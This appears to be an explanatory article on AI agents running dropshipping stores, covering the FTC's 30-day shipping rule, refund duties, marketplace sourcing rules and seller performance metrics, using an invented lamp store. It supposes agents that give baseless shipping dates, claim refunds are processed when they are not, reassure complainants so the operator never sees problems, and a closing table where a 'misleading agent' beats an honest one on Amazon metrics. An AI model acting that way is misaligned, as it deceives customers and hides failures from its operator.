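# Non-delivery and misrepresented fulfilment by AI agents that run dropshipping stores

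## How an AI agent runs a dropshipping store

Dropshipping is retail in which the seller does not hold the goods it sells. A customer orders and pays, the seller buys the item from a supplier, and the supplier ships it to the customer. The seller keeps the difference between the two prices. The business needs no warehouse and little capital. Nearly all of the daily work is done on a computer, including writing listings, tracking suppliers' prices and stock, passing on orders, and answering customers who ask where their parcels are.

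An AI agent can now do much of the work of running a dropshipping store. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out store tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. The operator is the person or company that sets the agent up, owns the accounts and receives the money. Like any dropshipping store, one run by an agent can take money for goods it cannot get, give a shipping date it has no basis for, send a different item from the one ordered, or leave a refund unpaid. But the agent both writes the promise to the customer and decides what to do when the goods cannot be supplied, and the operator may never see either.

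An invented store will serve as the example. Its agent sells a desk lamp for $40 and buys it from a supplier for $18.

### One lamp order, from listing to refund

The agent begins with the listing. It can read the supplier's catalogue entry, which gives a price, a photograph, a stock figure and an estimated processing time. A stock figure of 60 lamps means only that the supplier's data showed 60 at the last update. The agent has to infer that a lamp will still be there when somebody orders, and that it matches the photograph, since nobody at the store has handled one. The agent can get better evidence by asking for a supplier confirmation, which is a dated record that the supplier has the item and will ship it at a stated price.

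A customer then pays in full for a lamp that the store does not own, and the agent receives an order record with a name, an address and a payment status.

Next the agent orders the lamp from the supplier for $18. It gets back an order number and a charge, but it cannot see whether anyone has taken a lamp off a shelf. If the lamp has sold out or the price has jumped, the agent often finds out at this point, after the customer has paid. If the supplier now charges $45, the store loses $5 by filling the order and earns nothing by cancelling it with a full refund.

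The handover to the carrier is easy to misread because a tracking number usually exists as soon as the supplier prints a label, which can be days before the parcel leaves the building. Until the carrier's first scan, the agent has evidence only of a label. Later scans record where and when the carrier handled the parcel, but not what is in it. If a week passes without a scan, the parcel may be lost or slow, or the carrier may have missed a scan. The final "delivered" entry does not establish that the right person has the parcel or that it contains a lamp.

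For that reason, a complaint is often the first information the agent gets about the goods themselves. A customer might write that the box was empty or that a lamp is the wrong colour, and might attach a photograph. The agent has to weigh the complaint against a tracking record that may conflict with it.

Refunds are different because the agent has little to infer. A message that a refund is on its way doesn't confirm that the money was sent, but an agent with access to the payment account can check the record to see whether $40 went back to the customer.

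### Who holds the money, and why the model is lawful

The payment company or marketplace collects the customer's $40 and pays it to the operator, often within days, though it may hold the money longer. The table shows where the money goes in each possible outcome. It counts the payment company and the operator as one party and leaves out card fees, advertising and tax.

| State of the order | Customer has | Store side has | Supplier has |
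| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp listed, nobody has ordered | $40 | $0 | the lamp |
| Customer has paid | nothing yet | $40 | the lamp |
| Agent has paid the supplier | nothing yet | $22 | $18 and the lamp |
| Lamp delivered | the lamp | $22 | $18 |
| Refund before the supplier order | $40 | $0 | the lamp |
| Refund after the supplier order, lamp lost, supplier keeps its payment | $40 | −$18 | $18 |
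| No supplier order and no refund | nothing | $40 | the lamp |

In the last row, taking the money and doing nothing adds $40 to the bank balance, while delivering the lamp adds $22. The store keeps the extra money unless the customer wins a chargeback, which is a card payment that the buyer's bank reverses after a dispute, or a marketplace or regulator steps in. An agent instructed to raise the balance, with no other constraint, has a reason to delay both supplier orders and refunds.

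Selling goods before buying them is lawful. US law regulates what the seller says about shipping and what it owes customers when orders ship late, chiefly through the Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule (the Rule) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Large platforms also allow dropshipping under certain conditions. *The Dark Side of E-Commerce*, a 2024 study of dropshipping abuse by Arunasalam, Chu and colleagues, examined the policies of eBay, Amazon, Shopify and AliExpress and described how a compliant seller operates. Before listing anything, the seller makes a formal agreement with a supplier, who sets aside stock and agrees to fill the orders. The seller puts its own name on the package and handles returns, refunds and customer support.

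Such an agreement greatly reduces the risk that a customer pays for goods the seller cannot supply, because the supplier has made a commitment to the seller. Many stores have a weaker arrangement. An operator can import items from an open catalogue without reserving any units, which leaves the agent with only the stock figure to rely on. The weakest arrangement is abusive dropshipping, in which the seller lists other sellers' goods without any agreement and buys them in the customer's name after each sale. Arunasalam and colleagues trace unfilled orders and missing or fake tracking numbers to this practice, since the seller has no access to the other shop's inventory. Their study draws on forum threads, instructional guides, software and six interviews, so it explains how orders fail but does not give a failure rate.

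### What store agents can do in late 2026

Product documentation shows which functions are on sale, but it is a poor guide to how well these tools work. Zendrop's *The Best AI Agent for Dropshipping to Automate Your Store in 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells sourcing and fulfilment to dropshippers, surveys its own products and those of other firms. Zendrop's tools generate a store from a written prompt, with product pages and a starter catalogue. They also connect the store to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give AI models access to outside software. The assistant can then search for products, compare shipping options and delivery windows, look up orders and tracking, change a shipping address, and place the fulfilment order. Of the other firms' products, AutoDS monitors stock and prices and places orders automatically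 across several marketplaces, and Gorgias answers customers' questions about order status, tracking and returns.

Between them these functions cover the lamp order from listing to complaint. How much a person takes part varies a great deal.

A fixed script follows rules that the operator wrote beforehand. It sends each new order to the supplier and copies the tracking number into the order when one appears. Zendrop's *How to Automate Dropshipping With AI in 2026* (2026) describes most older dropshipping software this way. A script cannot handle a case outside its rules. If the supplier rejects the lamp order, the script logs an error, and the customer waits until somebody looks at it.

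An assistant with approval can read the store's live data and work out what to do next, but a person confirms important actions. Zendrop's own connection is an example. An operator can ask which orders are unfilled and what one would cost to fill, then tell the assistant to fill it. Zendrop requires confirmation before it charges or ships anything.

An agent that acts alone has the same connections but no confirmation step. When the supplier rejects the lamp order, the agent decides whether to try another supplier, wait, cancel, or write to the customer, and what to write. Zendrop says agents can't run a dropshipping store by themselves because people still need to choose products and make judgment calls. This is advice from a vendor whose product has a built-in approval step, not a test of what current models can do. An operator who connects a model directly to a shop, a supplier's ordering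 system and a payment card can technically leave that step out.

Real stores will often mix these arrangements. An operator might approve every supplier order, because orders cost money, but let the software answer customers freely, because replies seem to cost little. In the lamp store, the agent could then tell a customer on Monday that the lamp ships tomorrow, while the supplier order sits in a queue until the operator logs in on Thursday. The statement would be false even though every part of the system worked as designed. Approval can also become a formality, since a person who clicks "confirm" on 200 orders in a row is checking very little.

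### The four failures, and what falls outside them

Four kinds of failure matter for a store that is trying, at least on paper, to sell real goods:

- Selling goods that cannot be obtained. The agent lists the lamp as available and takes $40, but has no supplier able to provide it, or none at a price the store will pay.
- False shipping statements. The agent gives a shipping date without a reasonable basis, that is, without the information a prudent businessperson acting in good faith would need. Or it tells the customer that the lamp has shipped when the supplier has only printed a label.
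- Substitution. The customer receives goods that differ from the order in a way that matters to the buyer, such as a plastic lamp in place of a brass one.
- Unfilled preorders. The customer knowingly pays for a lamp that is not yet available. The promised date passes, and the store neither delivers nor returns the money.

Any of them can end in refund avoidance, in which the store withholds a refund it owes by refusing, not replying, or making a promise it does not keep. One can also lead to another. An agent that discovers it cannot get the lamp may give the customer a false shipping date, then send a cheaper lamp a week later.

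Some related frauds look much the same to the buyer but work differently. The operators of brand-impersonating shops never intend to ship anything. *Black Friday to Cyber Monday* (Erb, 2026) reports a November 2026 FTC warning about scammers who copy a genuine small business's website and swap in their own contact and payment details. AI tools can produce such shopfronts quickly, but there is no fulfilment process that could fail. Counterfeiting is the sale of fakes under somebody else's brand, and a counterfeit can arrive on time and match its photograph. Counterfeiting overlaps with substitution when the listing names a genuine brand and the supplier sends a fake.

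Triangulation fraud is unusual because the customer often gets exactly what they ordered. The shop takes the customer's $40, then buys the lamp from an ordinary retailer with a stolen card. The cardholder bears the loss or, once the bank reverses the charge, the retailer does. Abusive dropshipping looks similar from the outside, since in both cases the parcel comes from a shop the customer has never dealt with, but only triangulation fraud relies on a stolen card.

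### How many buyers report undelivered goods

Official complaint figures give a sense of scale, but they do not follow these boundaries, and the FTC's categories do not separate stores run by AI from stores run by people. Online shopping fraud was the second most reported type of fraud in 2024, after imposter scams, with 383,441 reports to the FTC, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). In 76% of the reports the person had lost money. Losses came to $432 million, with a median of $130. Dividing the total by the number of reports with a loss gives an average of roughly $1,480, so a minority of large losses accounts for much of the total. A $40 loss on a lamp is well below the median. The FTC does not verify the reports.

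Besides non-delivery, the category includes undisclosed costs, late delivery, refusal to honour a guarantee, and internet auctions, according to Pew Research Center's *About a third of Americans say they’ve had an online shopping scam*. Pew's 2024 count from the same database is slightly higher, at 387,398, probably because some reports reach the FTC after the year ends. Pew's series peaked at 462,949 in 2021.

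Figures for 2025 are larger but less specific. In its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses across all types of fraud. Shopping scams were the most reported type of scam on social media. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) found that more than 40% of people who lost money to a scam there had ordered something they saw in an ad, and that most said the goods never arrived. Erb cites an FBI figure of more than $503 million for 2025 losses from non-payment and non-delivery, but that figure combines buyers who received nothing with sellers who shipped goods and were never paid.

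Most people who lose money this way never tell the authorities, so surveys give a better idea of how common the problem is. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. When Pew Research Center surveyed 9,397 US adults in April 2025, 31% said they had at some point bought something online that never arrived and got no refund, and 12% said they had lost money on an undelivered or counterfeit item within the past year. That 12% is equivalent to over 30 million adults, while the FTC received fewer than 400,000 reports of such problems in 2024.

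## What the FTC's 30-day shipping rule requires

The Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule, which direct marketers sometimes call the "30-day rule", requires a seller to ship within the time it states, or within 30 days if it states none. A store that promises to ship a lamp in two days must therefore ship it in two days. If the store finds that it can't ship in time, it must get the customer's agreement to wait or refund the money without being asked.

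According to the FTC's *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2011), the agency began the rulemaking in 1971 and issued the Rule in 1975, after complaints that many mail-order firms shipped late, never shipped, or failed to refund promptly. The Rule took effect in February 1976. In 1993 the FTC added telephone orders, including purchases over a dial-up modem. Cable connections later made it unclear whether the Rule applied to every online sale. The FTC's *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2014) resolved this by covering all internet orders, including those from shopping apps. The same amendments shortened the refund deadline for ordinary credit cards from one billing cycle to seven working days, and set refund terms for payment methods the old text had not listed, such as debit cards.

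The Rule governs what a seller promises as well as what it ships. The FTC found that reasonable buyers expect goods to ship within the stated time, or within 30 days if the seller states none, and that the timing matters to them. A shipping date therefore implies that the seller has grounds for it, and a seller without grounds is deceiving the buyer. So a seller that guesses can break the Rule even if the parcel leaves on time. Missing the date without telling the buyer is a separate wrong, because the seller has changed the terms of the sale on its own and denied the buyer the chance to cancel and get the item faster elsewhere.

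The Rule clearly covers a lamp that a customer orders and pays for online. Its narrow exemptions are for seeds and growing plants, cash-on-delivery orders, magazine subscriptions and similar serial deliveries after the first shipment, and book-club-style plans that a separate FTC rule governs. The Rule also doesn't cover services, or goods that a store sends with an invoice payable on receipt, since the customer hasn't paid for those goods in advance. Custom-made goods are not exempt, which matters to stores that sell print-on-demand mugs and shirts. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, asked the FTC to exempt custom-made goods, but the FTC refused in 2011, partly because sellers could then have escaped the Rule by calling their goods "artisanal".

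### Before the sale: a reasonable basis

The seller's duties begin when it invites the order. At that moment it must have a reasonable basis to expect that it can ship within the time it states, or within 30 days if it states none. A time that the seller mentions only in small print doesn't count as stated, so the 30 days apply. (The limit is 50 days when the buyer applies to the seller for credit to pay for the goods, which few dropshipping stores offer.)

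The definitions in Part 435 don't include "reasonable basis", but an FTC staff guide for businesses explains the term. When the seller makes the statement, it must have information that would "satisfy a reasonable and prudent businessperson, acting in good faith", that the statement is true. The amount of evidence needed depends on the circumstances, but the guide lists four factors: demand, supply, the fulfilment system and records.

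To assess demand, the lamp store should forecast how many lamps it will sell, especially before it pays for advertising. Supply can be inventory on hand or adequate outside sources, so a dropshipper can comply without owning any lamps. But a stock figure of 60 is much weaker evidence if 20 other shops are selling from the same 60. The fulfilment system has to handle everything the store promotes in a season, so an agent that launches five promotions in a week should add up the orders it expects from all of them before it promises a date for any. The store's records should give a dated history of each order that is good enough to show which orders are approaching their deadlines.

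What a seller tells a customer during the sale can set the shipping deadline. In one of the guide's examples, an advertisement gives no shipping time, which would normally allow 30 days, but a sales representative tells the caller that the goods will ship in 72 hours. The seller then has 72 hours, and must ask the customer to agree to a delay if it can't ship until day ten. Under the guide, online sellers can also update the shipping time while they take an order, and the update replaces what the advertisement said. An agent's chat reply to a shopper would seem to work the same way, so a listing that promises shipment within ten days would not protect the store if the agent writes "it'll go out tomorrow" to close the sale.

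### When an agent writes the promise

The Rule has no provision on AI agents, although its definition of a telephone order has long covered calls in which machines speak. Whether an agent's shipping promise has a reasonable basis therefore depends on the general definition, which looks to the information the seller has, not to confidence. This matters because shop listings are full of lines such as "ships in 48 hours", and a language model asked to write a persuasive product page may add one without any supplier data to support it.

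In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Magistrate Judge's Report and Recommendation and Order* (2023), the judge rejected several grounds that an agent might rely on. The case involved a company that had drop-shipped wristbands and then sold pandemic masks. The judge found that good faith, a hope that Chinese restrictions would soon end, and eight years of shipping a different kind of product did not provide a reasonable basis. The judge also rejected the company's argument that its goods were in stock because its vendors in China had them, since the goods were in the suppliers' stock, not the company's. A listing that describes the lamp as "in stock" based on a catalogue figure has the same weakness.

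Suppose the lamp's supplier quotes one to three working days for processing, and the operator approves supplier orders once a day. An ordinary order could then take four working days to reach the carrier, and longer over a weekend. That might support a promise to ship within a week, but not within 48 hours. The FTC expects sellers to make this calculation, since its guide says they can set the promised time to include passing the order on and waiting for the fulfilment house to respond. A supplier confirmation would strengthen the case, as would a record of how long the last hundred lamps took to ship.

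An agent could have a better basis for its shipping promises than a part-time seller working from last week's spreadsheet. It can check the supplier's data every few minutes, compare promised with actual shipping times, and withdraw a listing as soon as stock reaches zero. The same access makes it harder for the store to plead ignorance. If the supplier's data showed no lamps at noon and the listing still promised 48-hour shipping at one o'clock, the store had information that contradicted its own promise. Because a web listing reaches new buyers every time somebody opens it, the sensible reading is that the store needs a basis for the promise for as long as the listing is up, not only on the day the agent wrote it.

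### After the sale: ship, ask or refund

The clock starts when the store has both the customer's payment and the details it needs to send the goods, regardless of when the bank credits the money or a marketplace releases it to the operator. The clock stops at shipment, which under the Rule means physically placing the goods in the carrier's possession, so printing a label is not enough.

If the store learns in between that it will be late, it has to work through these steps:

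1. Decide whether the lamp can ever ship. If it can't, cancel the order and refund the customer.
2. If the lamp can ship later, send a delay option notice. This must go out within a reasonable time after the store learns of the problem, and never after the original deadline.
3. If the deadline passes with no shipment and no notice, cancel and refund.
4. If the new date is going to slip as well, send a renewed notice before that date arrives.

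The store may cancel the order instead of asking, as long as it tells the customer and sends the refund by the time a notice would have been due. It may not send a substitute that differs materially from the lamp unless the customer expressly agrees beforehand.

In the delay option notice, the store must give a new shipping date or state that it can't provide one. It must also tell customers that they can cancel for a full and prompt refund, and give them a way to do so at the store's expense, such as a website or toll-free number. If there is no new date, the store must also explain the reason for the delay in enough detail for a customer to guess how long it might last. A customer who agrees to an open-ended wait can still cancel any time before the goods ship.

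The store needs a separate reasonable basis for the new date, or for saying that it doesn't know the date. An agent therefore can't make up a date to calm a customer, and it can't say the date is unknown when the supplier has just told it that the next batch arrives in October.

The seller may send the notice by email. Posting it only on the order-status page is risky, because a customer who doesn't check the page before the deadline has not received the notice in time.

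What happens when the customer doesn't reply depends on the notice.

| Notice sent in time | Effect of the customer's silence | Last day to ship without a reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First notice, new date no more than 30 days after the original deadline | Customer accepts the delay | The new date |
| First notice, later date or no date | Store must cancel if it hasn't shipped | 30 days after the original deadline |
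| Renewed notice | Store must cancel if it hasn't shipped | The date the customer had already accepted |
| None | Store must cancel if it hasn't shipped | The original deadline |

The store has to explain in the notice what happens if the customer doesn't reply, or the customer can't make a meaningful choice. Together, the rows mean that a store can't keep a customer waiting more than 30 days past the original deadline unless the customer expressly agrees.

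Once the customer cancels, or the Rule requires the store to cancel, the store must send the refund within seven working days, which is nine to eleven calendar days if there are no holidays. Only stores that extend credit themselves have longer, one billing cycle. If nothing has shipped, the store must refund everything the customer paid, including shipping and handling, and can't substitute store credit or vouchers. The supplier's conduct doesn't reduce the refund, so the lamp store still owes the customer $40 even if it has already sent $18 to a supplier who won't return it.

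The Rule also defines a refund. For an ordinary credit card, the store must send the card company an instruction to remove the charge and give the customer a copy showing the date and amount. For a debit card or similar payment, it can instruct the payment company to return the money and send the customer a statement of those instructions. An agent that only writes "your refund has been processed" has done neither of these things. If the store hasn't yet taken the money, it can tell the customer so and confirm the cancellation.

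### The July 1 order, and a lamp that "ships in 48 hours"

In the FTC guide's example of a delayed order, a customer orders on July 1 from a seller who has stated no shipping time but has good reason to expect to ship within 30 days. The shipping deadline is July 31.

On July 10 the seller realises that it will miss the July 31 deadline. Recent information from its suppliers supports a new shipping date of August 30, 30 days later. Within a few days it sends the customer a delay option notice explaining that it will treat silence as agreement to wait. The customer doesn't reply, so the seller may ship as late as August 30.

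On August 10 the seller finds that it will miss August 30 too, and promptly sends a second notice with another date. This time the customer's silence does not count as consent to the delay. The seller must cancel the order and refund the customer on August 30 unless the goods have shipped by then or the customer has expressly asked the seller to keep the order. By that date, a customer who ignored every message has waited 60 days from the order.

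Now suppose the lamp listing promises "ships in 48 hours", and a customer pays at 9 a.m. on July 1.

| Event | No shipping time stated | "Ships in 48 hours" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | July 1 | July 1, 9 a.m. |
| Deadline to ship or send a delay notice | July 31 | July 3, 9 a.m. |
| Latest new date that silence can accept | August 30 | August 2 |
| Longest wait for a customer who never replies | 60 days | 32 days |

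A supplier's rejection can leave the agent little time before the shipping deadline. Suppose the supplier rejects the order at 3 p.m. on July 2, leaving the agent 18 hours to get a lamp to a carrier some other way or send a proper notice with a shipping date it can support. The agent finds a second supplier, who confirms that a lamp will ship by July 10. If the agent emails the customer that evening and the customer doesn't object, the store can comply with the Rule by shipping on July 9. If the agent finds the second supplier but sends no notice until noon on July 3, the store must cancel the order and refund the customer's $40, even though a lamp is available.

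Without the four-word promise of 48-hour shipping in its listing, the store could have switched suppliers and shipped the lamp on July 9 without sending a notice. An agent with a sales target has an obvious reason to make that promise, but the problems it causes appear only later, in a different part of the agent's work.

Vaguer wording does little to loosen the deadline. FTC staff advise that a seller who claims to ship in 48 hours "most of the time" must ship or notify within 48 hours every time, because reasonable customers will expect that speed for their own orders. A store that says "In-stock items ship immediately" has to ship, notify or cancel immediately unless it tells the customer at the time of the order that the item is out of stock.

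Waiting for the operator's approval can also break such a promise. If Monday's supplier orders sit in the queue until Thursday, the store has missed the deadline for all of them. If the store sent no delay notices, the Rule requires refunds, and placing the supplier orders late with an apology doesn't comply.

### What happens when the records are missing

The Rule doesn't require sellers to keep records. But if the FTC sues and the seller has no documents establishing that it used systems and procedures to ship on time, section 435.2(a)(4) creates a presumption that the seller had no reasonable basis for its shipping dates. Section 435.2(d) creates a similar presumption for delay notices, cancellations and refunds. The seller can rebut either presumption, but it has the burden of proof.

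Partial records may not be enough. In the mask case, the company had no tracking numbers for 6.2% of its orders and no shipment or delivery information for 4.6%, and it produced no documents describing its procedures. The trial court applied the presumption. Writing for the federal appeals court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Zaappaaz, L.L.C*, Haynes (2025) declined to presume that the undocumented orders had arrived, because that would reward the company for the gaps in its records. A dissenting judge, Kurt Engelhardt, objected that section 435.2(a)(4) concerns shipment and not delivery, and that the majority had ignored the roughly 89% of orders with records. The Rule does define shipment as the handover to the carrier, which supports his reading of the text, but a seller would be unwise to rely on the dissent.

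The FTC recommends that sellers record, for each order, the date they received it, the date and contents of any delay notice, the date of any cancellation, what shipped and when, and the date of any refund. A store run by an agent will usually have most of this data, because shop software and message logs capture it automatically. Evidence of "systems and procedures" is harder to produce. If an agent decides case by case what to do about late orders, it leaves only a transcript of decisions, which a court would probably not call a procedure. Written instructions with fixed deadlines, plus logs showing that the agent followed them, would make a better defence.

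Much of the procedure doesn't need an AI model, since judgment is needed mostly in deciding what to promise. According to the guide, some businesses set internal deadlines earlier than the legal ones and automatically cancel and refund any order that misses them. A fixed script can do that by comparing two dates, and it would work even when the agent has misread a supplier's message or has a reason to keep the money.

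In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), FTC staff estimate that compliance takes an established business 50 hours a year and a new one 230 hours, most of that for setting up computer systems to handle orders. The 230-hour figure comes from the industry, and the FTC thinks the totals are probably too high because most firms would do much of this work anyway to keep their customers. Even so, an operator who generates a whole store from a written prompt in an afternoon should check whether the software does this work.

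### Who answers for the supplier's delay

Under the FTC's guide, the seller is responsible for complying with the Rule even when a drop shipper or fulfilment house ships the order. The seller is whoever solicits the order, because that party controls the shipping promise and chooses who will fill the order. If a store promises a lamp in two days and its supplier takes three weeks, the store is responsible for the violation.

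FTC staff consider four circumstances when deciding whether to recommend legal action, but these don't shift liability to the supplier.

- Whether the seller made all reasonable efforts to prevent violations. Examples are a contract that obliges the fulfilment house to follow the Rule or at least report problems promptly, test orders to check how fast it really ships, and a watch for unusual surges in complaints.
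- Whether the violations were genuinely unforeseeable and beyond the seller's control.
- Whether the seller neither knew of the violations when they happened nor had reason to know.
- Whether the seller, on discovering the failure, promptly took all reasonable steps to fix it and to make good the harm to customers.

A store with a formal supplier agreement can make a credible case on all four. An abusive dropshipper fails on the first because it has no supplier contract, and it will struggle to show that a stock-out was unforeseeable.

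Agents make some of these precautions easy. An agent could order one lamp a month to an address the operator controls and time the delivery, for $18 plus shipping. It could also count "where is my order" messages every hour and stop selling when the number jumps. But if the agent answers every such message with reassurance and the operator sees only the sales total, FTC staff could fairly conclude that the seller had reason to know of the problem, because the complaints were in the store's own inbox.

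On marketplaces, it can be unclear who must send delay notices. Many Amazon sellers pay Amazon to pack and ship their goods. In a 2025 footnote about how many businesses the Rule affects, the FTC noted that the duty to send these notices might then fall on either Amazon or the seller, but it did not settle the question.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, the figure in the guide, and the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) still listed it in July 2026. The government normally raises such penalties every year for inflation, but in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a shutdown had prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data that the formula requires.

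That maximum is more than 1,300 times the price of one lamp, though a court can impose less. For a small store, the more predictable cost may be consumer redress, which is money for the customers who lost out. The FTC can seek redress without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It can go back three years for redress and five for civil penalties. State authorities can also bring cases under their own consumer laws.

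### Europe counts to delivery

The European Union also has a 30-day default, but it applies to delivery rather than shipment. Under Article 18 of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, the trader must put the goods in the consumer's possession or control without undue delay and within 30 days of the contract, unless the two have agreed on another time.

The difference between a shipping deadline and a delivery deadline is large for goods that travel a long way. Suppose a customer orders a lamp on July 1 from a store that has stated no shipping or delivery time. An overseas supplier hands the parcel to a carrier on July 28, and it arrives on August 18. The store has met the Rule's July 31 shipping deadline, but under EU rules it would have missed the delivery deadline, which falls on the same day. An American seller can still face legal action over slow transit if it misled the customer about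 the arrival date, because the general ban on deceptive practices applies alongside the Rule.

European customers, however, have to do more themselves. ECC Ireland's *Late delivery*, advice from a consumer centre that handles cross-border purchases, tells buyers to email the business with a new deadline. They can cancel if the business refuses to deliver by then, or if a later date is no use to them. Under the Directive, too, customers usually give the trader a reasonable extra period first and end the contract only if that also passes. Under the American Rule, the seller must act first, and a customer who does nothing should eventually get the money back. An agent that sells in both markets therefore needs two dates for every order, the handover to the carrier for American customers and the arrival of the parcel for European ones.

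## What marketplaces and payment companies require of sellers

A store that sells through a marketplace has to follow the marketplace's rules as well as federal law. The marketplace's rules cover where the goods come from, whose name is on the parcel and how often orders may go wrong. They can affect a store much sooner than the law does, because a marketplace can hide listings or withhold money without going to court.

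### Where the goods may come from

The big marketplaces particularly object to sellers buying an item from another retailer after they have sold it, which abusive dropshipping relies on. Walmart calls this retail arbitrage. The table compares the rules in Amazon's guide to dropshipping, Walmart's *Shipping & Fulfillment Policy*, Etsy's help page and the Australian version of eBay's *Third-party fulfilment policy*. The TikTok Shop row relies on PPC Land's *TikTok Shop bans review bait inserts in 10 packing rules* (2026), a trade-press report on US rules published on September 3.

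| Marketplace | Main condition for dropshipping | Buying from another retailer after the sale | Stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Supplier agreement naming the store as the only seller | Banned, though staff posts differ on the exact limit | Store owns the goods before a customer buys them |
| eBay (Australia) | Store named on packing slips and invoices, buyer's data protected by contract | Banned, including for presales | Store owns the goods or has bought them in advance |
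| Walmart | Parcel names only the store or the manufacturer | Banned | Store owns the goods |
| TikTok Shop | Shipping through one of TikTok's own programmes | Banned | No ownership rule in the packing requirements |
| Etsy | Craft and party supplies only | Banned as reselling, with a few exceptions | Store made or designed the goods, with the same exceptions |

Amazon's rules centre on the "seller of record", the business that owns the goods before the customer buys them, sets the price, records the revenue and handles sales tax. Walmart's *Prohibited products policy* also requires sellers to own what they sell. Taken literally, the ownership requirement excludes a lamp store whose agent imports listings from an open catalogue. Yet Amazon's guide also says dropshippers pay for products after customers have bought them. A store can meet the ownership requirement and still pay later if it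 has an actual agreement with the supplier to transfer ownership of, say, 60 lamps at the start and bill the store as each one sells.

Amazon's staff have described the ban on buying from other retailers to fill orders in two ways. *Amazon drop shipping policies*, a post by Bryce_Amazon on the company's seller forum, forbids the practice if the shipment doesn't identify the store as seller of record or if anyone else's name appears on the paperwork or packaging. *Drop Shipping on Amazon*, also by Bryce_Amazon, lists it as not allowed, without conditions. The difference rarely matters, because a retailer that doesn't know it is filling another shop's order will normally put its own name on the box.

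This ban covers a purchase that an agent could easily consider helpful. Suppose the lamp's supplier sells out and the agent finds the same lamp for $30 at another retailer. If the agent orders it to the customer's address, the lamp ships on time and the store still makes $10. The Rule doesn't prohibit this, but Amazon, eBay, Walmart and TikTok Shop do. One bookseller on Amazon's forum defended a similar purchase, arguing that if a seller has lost a book, buying the customer a new copy from Amazon saves everybody the trouble of a refund. eBay says that buyers get confused when another retailer sends the parcel, and that the seller has given buyers' personal details to a company that may use them for something else. An operator who gives an agent a browser and a payment card should therefore explicitly forbid this kind of purchase.

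TikTok Shop and Etsy restrict dropshipping further. TikTok Shop ended independent shipping by US sellers on February 25, 2026, so a lamp store there needs a supplier who can work within one of TikTok's shipping programmes. Etsy wouldn't let the store sell ready-made lamps, but it does let an outside company, such as a print-on-demand service, make and ship items that the seller designed.

Shopify, which supplies software for independent shops, has much less strict guidance. In a 2023 guideline that Arunasalam and colleagues quote, it tells sellers to choose a reputable supplier, read the supplier's policies and talk with the supplier about its business. An operator could open a shop without doing any of this.

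Arunasalam and colleagues compared the guidelines of 20 platforms, counting Amazon's US and Canadian stores separately. They concluded that abusive dropshipping clearly breaks platform rules on supplier agreements, packaging and stock control. The excerpts they print support this unevenly. Only those from eBay, Amazon US and Walmart directly forbid buying from another retailer or seller after the sale. Mercari bans listing anything the seller doesn't possess, which would rule out honest dropshipping too. Flipkart requires sellers to keep every listed item in stock, and Daraz requires daily inventory updates. The excerpts from Ozon and Jumia concern only what goes on or in the parcel. The comparison does show that an abusive dropshipper will usually break some rule, wherever it sells.

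According to the same study, platforms enforce their rules mostly by relying on people to report bad sellers, and they suspend a seller only after enough reports arrive. Sellers on Amazon's forum complain of dropshippers who keep making sales despite pages of feedback about missing items. Those are anecdotes from competitors, but they are consistent with enforcement that depends on complaints.

### Four measures of a seller's performance

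Marketplaces also score sellers on what happens to their orders. Each measure is a simple fraction.

| Measure | Formula | Amazon | Walmart | TikTok Shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late shipment | Orders shipped after the expected ship date ÷ all orders | Under 4% | 5% or less | 4% or less recommended, possible action above 10% |
| Cancellation | Orders cancelled by the seller ÷ all orders | Under 2.5% | 2% or less | 2.5% or less |
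| Valid tracking | Orders with valid tracking ÷ orders shipped | At least 95% | At least 99% | At least 95% |
| Order defects | Orders with negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a chargeback ÷ all orders | Under 1% | No combined measure | No combined measure |

Walmart's *Seller Performance Standards*, updated in July 2026, set separate limits of 2% for items not received and 2% for one- and two-star ratings, rather than a combined defect rate. Walmart also expects sellers to deliver at least 90% of orders on time and to answer 95% of customer inquiries within 48 hours. The TikTok Shop figures come from two software vendors. GeekSeller's *TikTok Shop Update* (2026) gives the late-shipment limits, which TikTok Shop began enforcing again in April. Zendrop's *TikTok Shop Fulfillment Policy* gives the other two, but it still refers to shipping by sellers, so it may predate this year's changes.

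Amazon measures seller performance over different periods depending on the metric. It uses both 10-day and 30-day periods for late shipments (Amazon, *Late shipment rate*), 7 days for cancellations (Amazon, *Cancellation rate*), 60 days for order defects (Amazon, *Order defect rate*) and 30 days for valid tracking (Quincy_Amazon, *How to maintain a healthy Valid Tracking Rate*). In *How to Keep Your Amazon Valid Tracking Rate Above 95%*, Christine_Amazon describes the 95% minimum as a requirement to continue selling.

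Suppose the lamp store takes 500 orders through Amazon in a 30-day month, or about 117 a week. It can stay within Amazon's limits if it confirms 19 shipments late that month, cancels two orders in an average week, and has nine defective orders over two such months. The next table gives results for two invented versions of the store. It leaves cancelled orders out of the tracking figure and assumes the previous month was the same.

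| Amazon measure | Misleading agent | Honest agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late shipment, 30 days | 10 ÷ 500 = 2.0% | 10 ÷ 500 = 2.0% |
| Cancellation, worst week | 2 ÷ 117 = 1.7% | 6 ÷ 117 = 5.1% (fails) |
| Valid tracking, 30 days | 482 ÷ 492 = 98.0% | 464 ÷ 494 = 93.9% (fails) |
| Order defects, 60 days | 8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8% | 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% |

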